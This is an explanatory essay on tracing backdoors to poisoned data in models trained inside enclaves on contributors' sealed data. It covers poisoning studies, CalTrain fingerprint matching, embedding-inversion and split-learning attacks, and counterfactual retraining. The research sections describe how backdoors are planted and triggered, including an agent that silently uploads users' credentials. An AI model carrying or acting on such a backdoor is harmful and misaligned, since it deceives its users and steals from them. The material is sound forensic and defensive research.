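# Running training-data attribution inside trusted execution environments on contributors' sealed data

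## What does it mean to trace a model's fault to data that nobody may see?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which training data caused a machine-learning model to behave in a particular way. Researchers can normally inspect the training set, but not when several organisations train a model together on data they cannot show one another. For example, hospitals might want a diagnostic model, or banks a fraud detector, that none of them could train on its own records alone, but law or competition keeps them from sharing those records.

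One way around this is to train the model inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Each organisation, or contributor, sends its data in encrypted form. Only code inside the enclave can decrypt the data, and that code trains the model and outputs the finished version. The contributors' combined data, which stays encrypted outside the enclave, is called a sealed pool. If the model has a fault that came from someone's data, the fault is hard to investigate because the people who want to find its source have all agreed never to look at the data.

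### Ten contributors, 500 bad examples

Suppose ten contributors, A to J, each supply 100,000 training examples, such as labelled images or text documents, to a pool of one million. Of contributor G's examples, 500 contain a trigger, which is a small pattern such as a coloured square in the corner of an image or an odd string of characters in a text. These make up 0.5% of G's share and 0.05% of the pool. Each pairs the trigger with the answer an attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until someone shows it the trigger, and then it gives the attacker's answer. Behaviour planted in this way is called a backdoor. Months after the model's release, someone finds the trigger by accident, and the other nine contributors want to know where it came from.

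The difficulty of answering them begins with how training works. A model is a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training starts from random values and repeats one small step many times. The program takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's answers are (the loss), and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Then it moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, which describes an enclave training system called Myelin, write the step as

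θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(f, x)

where θ stands for the parameters, f for the model with its current parameters, x for the data, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, also known as the learning rate. A copy of the parameters saved along the way is a checkpoint.

The final parameters are therefore the starting values plus the sum of all these small moves, with no record of which example caused which move. With batches of 100, one pass over the pool takes 10,000 steps. About one step in twenty includes any of G's 500 examples, and each of those steps averages the bad example with about 99 harmless ones.

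### Are 500 examples enough?

Bad examples that make up 0.05% of a training set may be too few to do any harm. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on the theory of backdoors, puts the usual requirement for reliable attacks at 1% or more. By that measure, G would need at least 10,000 bad examples.

For large language models, the success of a poisoning attack seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the rest, all of the two smallest sizes, on half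 or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

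The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones. If ten more honest contributors join the sealed pool, G's share halves, but the backdoor probably survives and the investigators have twice as much data to search.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and later work has found quite different numbers for others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports success rates above 90% from just 23 poisoned examples in an adapter, a small trainable add-on to an existing model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more elaborate behaviour, in which an agent does what the user asks but also uploads the user's credentials without mentioning it. Across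 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, results varied widely with the random seed, and four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples but different seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

Planting such behaviour in pretraining so that it survives the clean training that follows seems harder still. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 poisoned documents into the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter agent. The backdoor survived, but weakly. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the agent ran the attacker's command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, the figure rose to 20%. In its own summary of the 250-document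 study, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours.

So 500 examples would be more than enough for gibberish but probably too few for a hidden upload. All these experiments ran outside enclaves, but there is little reason to expect different results inside one, since an enclave changes who can observe the computation without changing the computation itself. Hynes and colleagues got the same 89.5% test accuracy from an image classifier with and without an enclave when they added no noise for privacy.

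### How the pool works

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Citadel*, set out the simplest arrangement, with a single enclave, before building a larger system of their own. Applied to the ten contributors it runs like this:

1. The parties agree on the training code. Every contributor has to read it, or find someone to read it, because this code will handle the data in plain form.
2. Each contributor encrypts its examples with a key of its own and uploads them to ordinary storage. The machine's operator holds the encrypted files and none of the keys.
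3. The operator starts an enclave containing the agreed code. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash, a short digest that changes if any part of the code changes, and signs it. This signed statement is the attestation. Each contributor compares the hash with that of the code it approved, and keeps its key if they differ.
4. A satisfied contributor opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave and sends its key through it.
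5. The code in the enclave fetches the data, checks where they came from, and decrypts them. For this Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, use AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that attaches a tag which only a holder of the contributor's key can produce. The code throws away anything with a bad tag.
6. Training runs, the model leaves, and the host destroys the enclave together with the decrypted data.

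Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes a commercial service in which contributors specify in advance what an attestation must show, and access controls let a program reach the data only if it meets those conditions. The parties test the program on mock data before approving the production version. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed the service on Intel hardware and found no major vulnerabilities in its design or implementation.

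Once the enclave has gone, an investigator has only the model, the encrypted files if somebody kept them, and whatever records the code wrote out before it stopped. A training log, with checkpoints and other notes from the run, exists only if the contributors agreed to it beforehand. A later investigation also needs new code in a new enclave, with a new attestation, and every contributor, including G, has to release its key again. These conclusions follow from the way the keys work, not from an experiment.

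### Why the seal also protects the poisoner

G's 500 examples pass every check in that procedure. Their tags are valid because G made them. Authentication keeps outsiders' data out of the pool, but G is a contributor. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* notes that "encrypted data isn't necessarily trusted data".

In an open dataset, somebody might have noticed 500 images with the same coloured square, and after the incident an engineer could have searched for the square in an afternoon. In the sealed pool, contributor A may not look at G's data, because the confidentiality that protects A's patients also covers G's data. Gu and colleagues call this conflict between data confidentiality and model accountability a paradox. They were describing schemes where each participant trains on its own premises and sends in only the resulting updates, so no investigator can reach the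 data. Investigation is slightly easier in a sealed pool, because the data are in one place and a program that everybody has approved can read them, even though no person may.

The program could start by searching the data for the trigger, which might settle the matter if the trigger is a rare string. But the trigger somebody discovers may differ from the one in the data, and a trigger can also be ordinary text. Hu and colleagues, for example, used any file path containing a particular company's name as one of their triggers. An honest contributor could have thousands of documents containing such paths, so finding the pattern in someone's data does not show that those data taught the model its behaviour.

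A correct answer also does not show bad intent. Gu and colleagues list three kinds of harmful contributor: malicious ones, careless ones with mislabelled data, and honest ones whose computers an attacker has taken over. G may also be a victim if it collected part of its share from the web, where outsiders can plant text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a pretraining corpus. An outsider who wants 250 documents in the corpus would have to plant comments on between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Poisoning the pool is much easier for a malicious contributor, because everything it seals goes straight in.

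### Who distrusts whom

Four parties have a stake in the investigation.

| Party | What it may learn | Whom it distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Their own data, the code that handles the data, the attestation, and the model if the agreement gives it to them | One another, the machine operator and the model owner |
| Machine operator | That a job is running, for how long, and on how much encrypted data | Has no secret in the pool; the others distrust the operator |
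| Model owner | The finished model | The contributors, who may poison the model or try to copy it, and the operator |
| Person who reports the fault | Whether the report held up | The model owner, who may prefer not to know |

Real agreements differ in who receives the model. In the design of Gu and colleagues, the contributors jointly own the model and all receive it. Zhang and colleagues give it to a separate owner, who also wants to hide the training method. This conflicts with the contributors' need to read the code, so Zhang and colleagues split the program between different enclaves. Contributors can inspect the part that handles the data, while the part that handles the model stays private.

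Much of the work on sealed training assumes that no contributor will poison the data. Hynes and colleagues assume that every contributor supplies honest data and place poisoning out of scope. Zhang and colleagues assume that participants are curious about each other's secrets but follow the rules. Google Cloud lists a malicious data owner among its attackers, mainly one who feeds in skewed data to learn about other people's data, and leaves the defence to whoever writes the program. Gu and colleagues allow for poisoners, but they expect contributors to hand over suspect examples when investigators ask, which a guilty contributor is unlikely to do.

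The person who reports the fault hardly figures in these designs. The other parties have reason to be wary of this person too, because they supply the input that starts the inquiry and could use a false report to find out what somebody's data contain.

### Secret, correct, harmless

Someone who calls joint training in an enclave "safe" may be promising any of three things, and G's case pulls them apart.

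Secrecy during the computation means that nobody outside can read the data while training runs. The hardware provides this if its maker built it properly and guarded the signing keys, nobody breaks into the chip, and the program's timing and pattern of memory accesses reveal nothing about the data. The last condition is the least likely to hold. Gu et al. and Zhang et al. do not consider such side-channel attacks.

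Correctness means that the agreed code ran, unaltered, on the data the contributors sent. Attestation supports this by identifying the code, but a training program with a bug can still get a valid signature. Similarly, attestation can establish that a certain attribution procedure ran and named contributor G, but experiments are needed to test how well that procedure identifies the responsible contributors.

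The third promise is that the output does no harm, which no enclave ensures. Hynes and colleagues point out that a training algorithm could set θ = x, copying the data into the parameters. An enclave would run that algorithm in secret, the attestation would be accurate, and the model owner would receive a patient file. Ordinary models leak less directly, but an outsider can sometimes tell whether a given example was in the training data. This attack is called membership inference, and Zhang and colleagues say their system does not stop the model owner from trying it.

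Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. It guarantees that changing one example, or one contributor's data, changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. It also reduces accuracy. The accuracy of Hynes and colleagues' image classifier fell from 89.5% to 84.4% when they trained it with both differential privacy and algorithms designed to resist side channels.

A backdoor is also a harmful output, and the model with G's trigger came from a run that was both secret and correct. The result of an investigation is another output. Just naming G reveals something about its data to nine competitors, and listing the 500 examples would reveal much more.

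### Routes back to the data

Data attribution is used to test whether the model would still respond to the trigger if certain training examples had been missing. Investigators can look for the individual examples responsible, in this case 500 out of a million, or for the contributor responsible, in this case one out of ten. Using attribution after an incident to find who or what was responsible is called traceback. There are three main ways to do it.

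Matching computes the model's internal representation of the input that set off the fault, then finds the training examples whose stored representations, or fingerprints, are closest to it. Counterfactual retraining trains the model again without G's data, then without A's, and so on, and checks each time whether the trigger still works. Influence scores, which need no retraining, use gradients to estimate how far each training example pushed the model towards the bad answer.

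Only retraining without a contributor's data directly tests whether the fault would have occurred without it, and differences between random seeds can make the result unclear. Retraining also takes the most compute, up to ten full training runs for ten contributors. Matching measures how closely training data resembles the model's faulty output, and data that resembles the output is often, but not always, responsible for it. Influence scores approximate the result of retraining, with an accuracy that depends on the model and on how much of the training log is still available.

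## Can a trigger be matched to the sealed examples that taught it?

CalTrain, a 2018 system from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and ByteDance, comes close to matching a trigger to the sealed examples that taught it. It uses Intel's SGX enclaves to train a shared image classifier on a sealed pool of images, and it keeps a fingerprint of each image. When the model misclassifies an input, users can look up the training images that most resemble it and find out who supplied them.

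### A network cut in two

An SGX enclave of that period had 128 megabytes of protected memory and no access to a graphics processor, so it was poorly suited to training a large network. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Gu and colleagues therefore split the network in CalTrain, running the early layers inside the enclave with the decrypted images and the later layers outside it on ordinary hardware.

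At each training step, the enclave decrypts a batch of images, runs them through the early layers and sends their output (the intermediate representation) to the later layers, which run outside the enclave. The later layers complete the prediction, compute the loss and send error values back for the enclave to use in updating the early layers. When training ends, each contributor receives the whole model, with the early layers encrypted under that contributor's key.

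The intermediate representations are unprotected once they leave the enclave, and the output of the first few layers often still looks like the original picture. To decide how many layers to keep inside, the team turned each layer's output into images and gave them to a second classifier. They compared its predicted class probabilities for these images with those for the original picture, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence was at least as large as it would be for a uniform guess, they treated the layer's output as safe to release. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the first three layers' outputs still revealed the pictures, and the team concluded that the first four layers belonged in the enclave.

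The protection added little training time. An epoch, or one pass over the data, took 6% longer with two of the network's ten convolutional layers (the layers that hold its weights) in the enclave, and 22% longer with all ten. At the recommended cut, the overhead was 8.1%. These figures come from a desktop processor, and the slowdown would probably be larger relative to training on a graphics processor. Accuracy reached about 83% with and without the enclave, but the accuracy test enclosed only two layers, fewer than the leakage test showed were needed.

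### Fingerprints and the query

After training, a second enclave loads the complete network and passes every training image through it once. For each image it stores a record of four items:

Ω = [F, Y, S, H]

F is the fingerprint, the normalised output of the network's penultimate layer, which combines the features that all the earlier layers have extracted. Y is the label, S the contributor who sent the image, and H a hash of the image. When someone later finds a wrong answer, the investigation runs as follows:

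1. The user runs the faulty input through the model and notes the label it gives, Y, and the penultimate-layer output, F_test.
2. The database compares F_test with every stored fingerprint that has the same label, using the L2 distance ‖F_test − F‖, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.
3. The sources of the closest records show which contributors to ask.
4. Those contributors hand over the original images, and the investigators hash them and compare the results with H. A contributor who substitutes a harmless picture gets caught here.

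In the ten-contributor example, G's 500 images all carry the label the attacker wants, so the search covers only that class. If the network has learned to treat the coloured square as a feature, the faulty input and G's images should produce similar outputs at the penultimate layer, whatever else the pictures show. Gu and colleagues use this similarity to model which training examples caused the fault.

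Only part of the procedure ran in an enclave. Gu and colleagues trained the early layers and did the fingerprinting there, but they do not describe putting the database or the search inside one. They describe the database as an online service, and they wrote the search with SciPy, an ordinary Python library.

### The face-recognition test

The team tested the search on a backdoor that other researchers had planted in VGG-Face, a face-recognition model, rather than on a model trained with CalTrain. A stamp in the bottom right corner of a photograph made the model identify anyone as A.J. Buckley. The team fingerprinted the poisoned images and the ordinary training images of Buckley, using 2,622 numbers per image. When they reduced the fingerprints to two dimensions and plotted them, the poisoned training images overlapped with the stamped test images, while Buckley's ordinary images lay apart.

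The paper shows three searches, each with the nine nearest training images. For a stamped photograph of Ridley Scott, all nine were poisoned. For one of Eleanor Tomlinson, six were poisoned and three were pictures of women that the original dataset had wrongly labelled as Buckley. For a stamped photograph of Buckley, all nine were ordinary pictures of him.

The third result is reasonable, since the model's answer was correct and there was no error to trace. But the input carried the trigger and still led only to clean images. A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, and CalTrain has no threshold beyond which it reports no match. Someone could therefore file a false report to demand images from an honest contributor.

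Gu and colleagues claim that CalTrain finds poisoned data "accurately and precisely", but they do not report how many stamped images led to poisoned ones, or how often the search returned harmless data. They also do not describe dividing the images among contributors, so the experiment did not measure whether CalTrain would identify the right contributor. The overlap in the plot is encouraging, but three displayed cases and a plot are weak evidence for accusing a contributor.

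The mislabelled women also revealed a problem with the dataset's labels. The team went through all 1,000 images listed for Buckley and found that 49.7% showed him, 24.3% clearly showed someone else, and 26.0% had dead links. Fingerprint matching can therefore turn up honest mistakes as well as sabotage. But the team established this by opening a public dataset and looking at the faces, which the members of a sealed pool have agreed not to do.

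### What the prototype left out

Because of Intel's licensing rules for enclaves, the prototype did not perform remote attestation but assumed it had already happened. Contributors would therefore have had no proof of which code was reading their images. The design also ignores side-channel attacks.

Contributors to CalTrain submit their labels unencrypted. This reveals some of what the pool is supposed to hide, because the label on a face is a person's name and the label on a hospital scan may be a diagnosis. CalTrain also has no way to force a guilty contributor to hand over its images in the last step of the investigation. Contributors could agree in advance that a refusal counts as an admission, or that an enclave will keep a sealed copy of the images and the means to open it, but CalTrain includes neither arrangement.

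### Can anyone turn a fingerprint back into a picture?

Gu and colleagues claim that nobody can rebuild a training image from its fingerprint. They argue that known reconstruction attacks require the attacker to run the model, which the machine operator can't do even if it steals the fingerprints, because it never gets the early layers in readable form. The contributors can run the whole model but never receive the fingerprints.

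This protection is lost if any contributor passes the model to the operator. Gu and colleagues expect that no contributor would, since doing so would expose that contributor's own data too. But with ten contributors, each holds a copy that could be passed on, including G.

Recent attacks on face recognition can reconstruct a face from its embedding (the general name for representations such as these fingerprints) with little access to the system. *LBFTI* (2026) and *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) both assume an attacker who has a stolen embedding and can submit pictures to the system and see the resulting embeddings. Without knowing the model's internals, the attacker can use a large set of public faces and their embeddings to train a network that turns embeddings back into faces. *DiffMI* (2025) observes that people often assume embeddings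 are anonymous because they discard pixel-level detail, although attackers can use them to produce realistic faces that preserve the person's identity.

Attacks on text embeddings have also become easier. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples and reports that earlier methods trained on 100,000 to several million. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked pairs of text and embedding, only the ability to query the model. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) assumes the same access, which any customer of a commercial embedding service has. An attacker also does not have to recover a document word for word. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) treats learning some of the confidential content as the more realistic threat.

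CalTrain's query service could leak fingerprints too. *DiffMI* lists similarity scores returned to clients as one source of leakage, and CalTrain's users upload a fingerprint directly, so they can choose any numbers they like. If q is the uploaded fingerprint, F the stored one, and both have length 1, then

‖q − F‖² = 2 − 2 q·F

and each exact distance gives one linear equation in the unknown F. About 2,622 well-chosen queries that all return the same stored image would be enough to solve for its fingerprint. A contributor could then hold both the model and the fingerprint, the combination that the design is meant to prevent. This follows from the geometry and not from an experiment, and it requires the service to report distances. Returning only a contributor's name would close off this route.

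#### Attacks without the early layers

An attacker may not need the missing layers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that starts with only a collection of text embeddings from an unknown model. It learns to translate these into the embedding space of a known model, using only the overall arrangement of the points in each. The attacker can then run standard inversion tools on the translations. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of 50 sampled corporate emails, as judged by another language model.

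Vec2vec needs many embeddings from the unknown model. In one test, it paired 1% of texts correctly with 10,000 embeddings and 81% with 50,000. A pool of a million examples would be more than enough. On medical records, correct pairings ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the two models. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, was mostly weak. Jha and colleagues tested general-purpose encoders, whereas CalTrain's fingerprints come from a classifier trained on private data, so the attack may not work on them.

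An attack by Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, comes much closer to CalTrain's situation. In split learning, a client runs the early layers of a network on its own premises and a server runs the rest. The server sees what CalTrain's operator sees: the intermediate representations, the later layers and the labels. Zhu and colleagues gave it public images of a similar kind and had it proceed like this:

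1. The server trains its own imitation of the early layers on the public images. It keeps the real later layers fixed, so the imitation has to produce representations that those layers can use.
2. Another network, a discriminator, tries to tell the imitation's representations from the client's real ones. The imitation learns to fool it.
3. A decoder learns to turn the imitation's representations back into pictures. A second discriminator pushes it to produce realistic pictures from the client's representations as well.

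On CIFAR-10, with 15 of 20 layers hidden from the server, the reconstructed images had a mean squared error below 0.025 on pixel values between 0 and 1. With nine layers hidden, the reconstruction was nearly perfect. Cutting the public dataset to 5% of the private one's size raised the error only from 0.021 to 0.030. Wider networks, which send out more numbers per image, were easier to attack.

CalTrain hid four of its 18 layers, and they were wider than the ones Zhu and colleagues attacked. The operator could probably have reconstructed training images during training, without using the fingerprints. Nobody seems to have tried this on CalTrain itself, whose random rotations and distortions would at least have made the recovered images differ from the originals. CalTrain's own leakage test could not detect the danger, because it measured whether a classifier recognised the raw representation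 and did not involve training a decoder. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes several other attacks that also work by simulating the hidden layers.

Fingerprints need the same protection as the images they were computed from. They come from deeper in the network than these representations, and Zhu and colleagues found that depth makes reconstruction harder. But an operator with the real later layers and a good imitation of the early ones has a rough copy of the entire model, which Gu and colleagues assumed an outsider could not get.

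### No clear successor

The obvious remedy is to keep the whole network, the fingerprints and the search inside an enclave and release only a contributor's name. Newer enclaves have far more memory, and some include a graphics processor, so the original reason for splitting the network largely no longer applies. A million fingerprints, each made up of 2,622 four-byte numbers, would take up about 10 gigabytes.

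Yet as of October 2026, no published system appears to rebuild CalTrain in this form. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) presents Citadel++, which handles each owner's data in a separate enclave but does not aim to trace faults. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes pooled training in an enclave that attests which organisations contributed data and how the training ran. Such a record would prove that G and the other nine contributors took part, but not whose data taught the trigger. The nearest later work on tracing is *UTrace* (2024), on poisoning forensics in private collaborative learning.

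### Searching text

CalTrain's search relies on class labels, which a language model's training documents do not have. Investigators can search the text itself instead, and this now works at a very large scale outside enclaves.

The basic tool is the suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in the list, so a binary search can find them in about 40 steps, even among trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this to connect answers from the Allen Institute for AI's open language models with the models' complete training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those made up of the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation.

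OLMoTrace looks for matches to the model's answer, which does not always work for a backdoor. If the trigger makes an agent run a particular command, that command may well appear in the poisoned documents. But if the trigger makes the model produce random gibberish, the answer will have no long match anywhere. An investigator would then search for the trigger instead, which the same kind of index allows.

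| System | Text searched | Storage for the index | What it finds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | 40 TB of solid-state disk | Exact matches | 4.46 seconds on average for a whole answer |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini* | 46 TB | 20 TB | Exact matches | Up to 0.4 seconds to count a short phrase |
| Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2* | 1.4 trillion tokens | 21.6 TB | Similar wording | Under 0.28 seconds for 95% of queries |

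Exact search fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it fell about 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method at ranking the true source highly. Each renamed variable broke the match into short pieces that many unrelated files shared.

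SoftMatcha 2 allows for such changes. It represents words as vectors, with related meanings close together, and scores a candidate phrase mainly by its least similar word. For example, "bronze medals" scores about 0.62 as a match for "gold medal". Added or missing words also lower the score, though a word like "the" lowers it less than one that carries more meaning. The number of possible variations grows exponentially with the length of the phrase, so the program builds them a word at a time and drops any that never occur in the corpus. Yoneda and colleagues used it to find test questions in training data that exact search had missed. It should also be able to find a reworded trigger, provided the trigger consists of ordinary words, since a random string has no synonyms.

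Searching by embeddings of whole passages is looser still. Yoneda and colleagues say it matches coarse topics and ignores word order. An investigator might use it to narrow a million documents to those about a certain company, but it would not separate the poisoned ones from the rest.

### Could the index run in an enclave?

An index of the ten contributors' documents could probably be built inside an enclave. A million documents of 5,000 characters each come to about 5 gigabytes. Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array, which is 44% of the size of the text, or a little over 2 gigabytes here. Xu and colleagues indexed 8.7 gigabytes in 324 seconds with a peak of about 24 gigabytes of memory, which a current confidential virtual machine can provide. None of these systems has a published test inside an enclave, so this is an estimate from their ordinary requirements.

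The index would have to stay sealed because an FM-index contains enough information to reconstruct the original text, so anyone who obtained it could recover the whole pool. Infini-gram mini reconstructs text from its index every time it displays a document.

At the scale of OLMoTrace, the index is too large for memory and stays on disk. Liu and colleagues calculate that each token of an answer takes about 960 random disk reads, because each of 12 parts of the corpus needs 40 search steps with two reads each. An enclave could encrypt everything on the disk, but the machine's operator would still see which blocks it read. Since the index is in alphabetical order, the locations of those reads would reveal something about the phrase being searched for.

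### Where matching fails

An attacker can leave both the trigger and the wrong label out of the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, every image has its correct label, and the damage comes from pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. A search of G's images for the coloured square would find nothing. Fingerprints might still work, because some of these attacks move an image's internal representation towards the target's. However, CalTrain's experiment tested only visible stamps.

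A language model can learn a backdoor from examples that show only good behaviour. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to behave well, as the Terminator does in the sequels. The model turned malicious when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set and the Terminator is a villain. In another experiment, they trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. An investigator who searched the training data for telegraphs would have no reason to select the bird names. Betley and colleagues did not test whether such data would work in a realistic poisoning attack or get past existing defences.

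A trigger that someone finds by accident may differ only slightly from the planted one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested 42 variations of the planted trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The model had learned a narrower pattern than the researchers expected. They had thought that any technical authority cited with a section number would set it off. If this result is typical, an accidental trigger will usually share some wording with the planted one, and a search for fragments of the accidental trigger has a fair chance of working.

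Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the model's answer, and the same caution applies to fingerprints. Suppose contributor C's scanner prints a small coloured square in the corner of every image. Some of C's images have the same label as G's, and a search for the trigger returns images from both contributors. C's images might be irrelevant, or they might have strengthened the connection between the square and the label without C's knowledge. Their distance from the faulty input can't show which is true, and the direct way to find out is to retrain the model without them.

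## Can the model be retrained inside the enclave without one contributor?

If the enclave retrains the model without contributor C's scans and the coloured square still produces the attacker's answer, the model didn't need C's squares to learn that response. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026), a survey of ways to measure what training data contribute to a model, defines a training example's effect as the change in a measure such as the loss after retraining without that example.

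For whole contributors, let D be the sealed pool, D_i the data from contributor i, and T the training procedure. The effect of contributor i is

E_i = s(T(D)) − s(T(D \ D_i))

where s is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's answer. Investigators who have only one faulty input can use the loss for the attacker's answer on that input. The loss rises when the model becomes less inclined to give that answer, so they look for a contributor whose removal raises it.

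Suppose the released model gives the attacker's answer for 98% of stamped pictures, the model trained without G does so for 1%, and the nine models each trained without one other contributor stay close to 98%. G's effect is then 97 percentage points, and each other contributor's is about zero.

### What the enclave has to keep

To repeat the job, the enclave needs:

- the sealed pool and the contributors' keys to it
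- the training code, in the version that the contributors approved
- the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data
- the order in which the code read the examples
- the random seeds, which fix the model's starting values and any later random choices

Everything needed for retraining is small and easy to store, except the pool of contributors' data. That data may be gone by the time anyone asks for it. *UTrace* notes that contributors may be unavailable, or that privacy law may have required them to delete records after training.

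G could also refuse to release its key, but this would not protect it, because the test of G needs only the other nine contributors' data and can use the released model as the comparison. The refusal would prevent the other nine tests, since the enclave can't train on "everyone except A" without G's share. G could instead submit clean copies of its 500 bad examples. Every retrained model would then lack the backdoor, and all ten contributors would look responsible. An eleventh run on the whole pool would reveal the substitution, because that model would lack the backdoor too. Checking the submitted files against stored hashes of the originals, like CalTrain's, would also reveal it. Nobody seems to have published a retraining test of this kind in an enclave, so these points are inferred from the procedure, not from an experiment.

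Removing contributor G, who supplied a tenth of the pool, also takes about ten examples out of each batch of 100. The code can either run the smaller batches in their original order or refill them from the remaining data, and refilling cuts the run from 10,000 steps to 9,000. Keeping the original batches makes the runs with and without G easier to compare. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, does this in its retraining tests, where the runs with and without an example share their starting values, data order and division into batches.

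The retrained models should stay in the enclave, since anyone who could compare the released model with one trained without G might learn something about G's data. The investigators need only the ten test results.

### One run may accuse the wrong contributor

Training twice on the same data usually gives two different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) expresses the result of a run as

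f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

where S is the training data, ξ the randomness of the run (for example, data order and starting values), F(S) the average result over many runs, and ε the noise. The noise can be large. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three reinforcement-learning runs with identical settings and different seeds, in which the strength of one behaviour came out at 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The SilentCall backdoors varied even more between seeds when the number of poisoned examples was close to the minimum.

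This matters most for a backdoor that takes hold in only some training runs. Suppose G's examples plant it in seven runs out of ten, regardless of who else is in the pool. Of the nine runs that each leave out an honest contributor, two or three will lack the backdoor by chance, and the contributors left out of those runs will look as guilty as G.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) measures influence with a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on the whole dataset, and the alternative is that it was trained without the suspect data. If the results of many training runs of each kind are hard to tell apart, the suspect data had little influence. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of runs with the data and hundreds without, so *f-INE* estimates it from gradients in a single run.

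Detecting a strong backdoor takes far fewer runs. Suppose the enclave trains five models on the whole pool and five without G, and all five without G have lower attack success than all five with G. If G's data made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 252 times. Testing all ten contributors this way takes 55 runs and keeps the chance of falsely accusing any of them below 4%. With three runs with G and three without, the chance for each contributor would be one in 20, which is too high for testing ten contributors. LoRIF's retraining test used 50 seeds and 2,550 runs of a small language model, but it measured the effect of removing single examples, which is much smaller than the effect of removing a whole contributor.

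Comparing only the averages can hide how much the effect of removing data varies between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two data points with the same average effect: removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how the whole distribution of results depends on the data. For a backdoor, the investigators should report every run, to show whether removing a contributor's data abolishes the trigger in half the runs or weakens it slightly in all of them.

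#### This model, or models like it?

Investigators could avoid the noise by fixing the seeds and the data order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution. They split the average squared error of a prediction f̂ about retraining into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better attribution method can reduce the first term after the equals sign. The second term comes from the randomness of training, and no method can attribute it to data. Holding everything random fixed makes the second term zero, but it also changes the question from what models trained without G usually do to what this particular model would have done without G.

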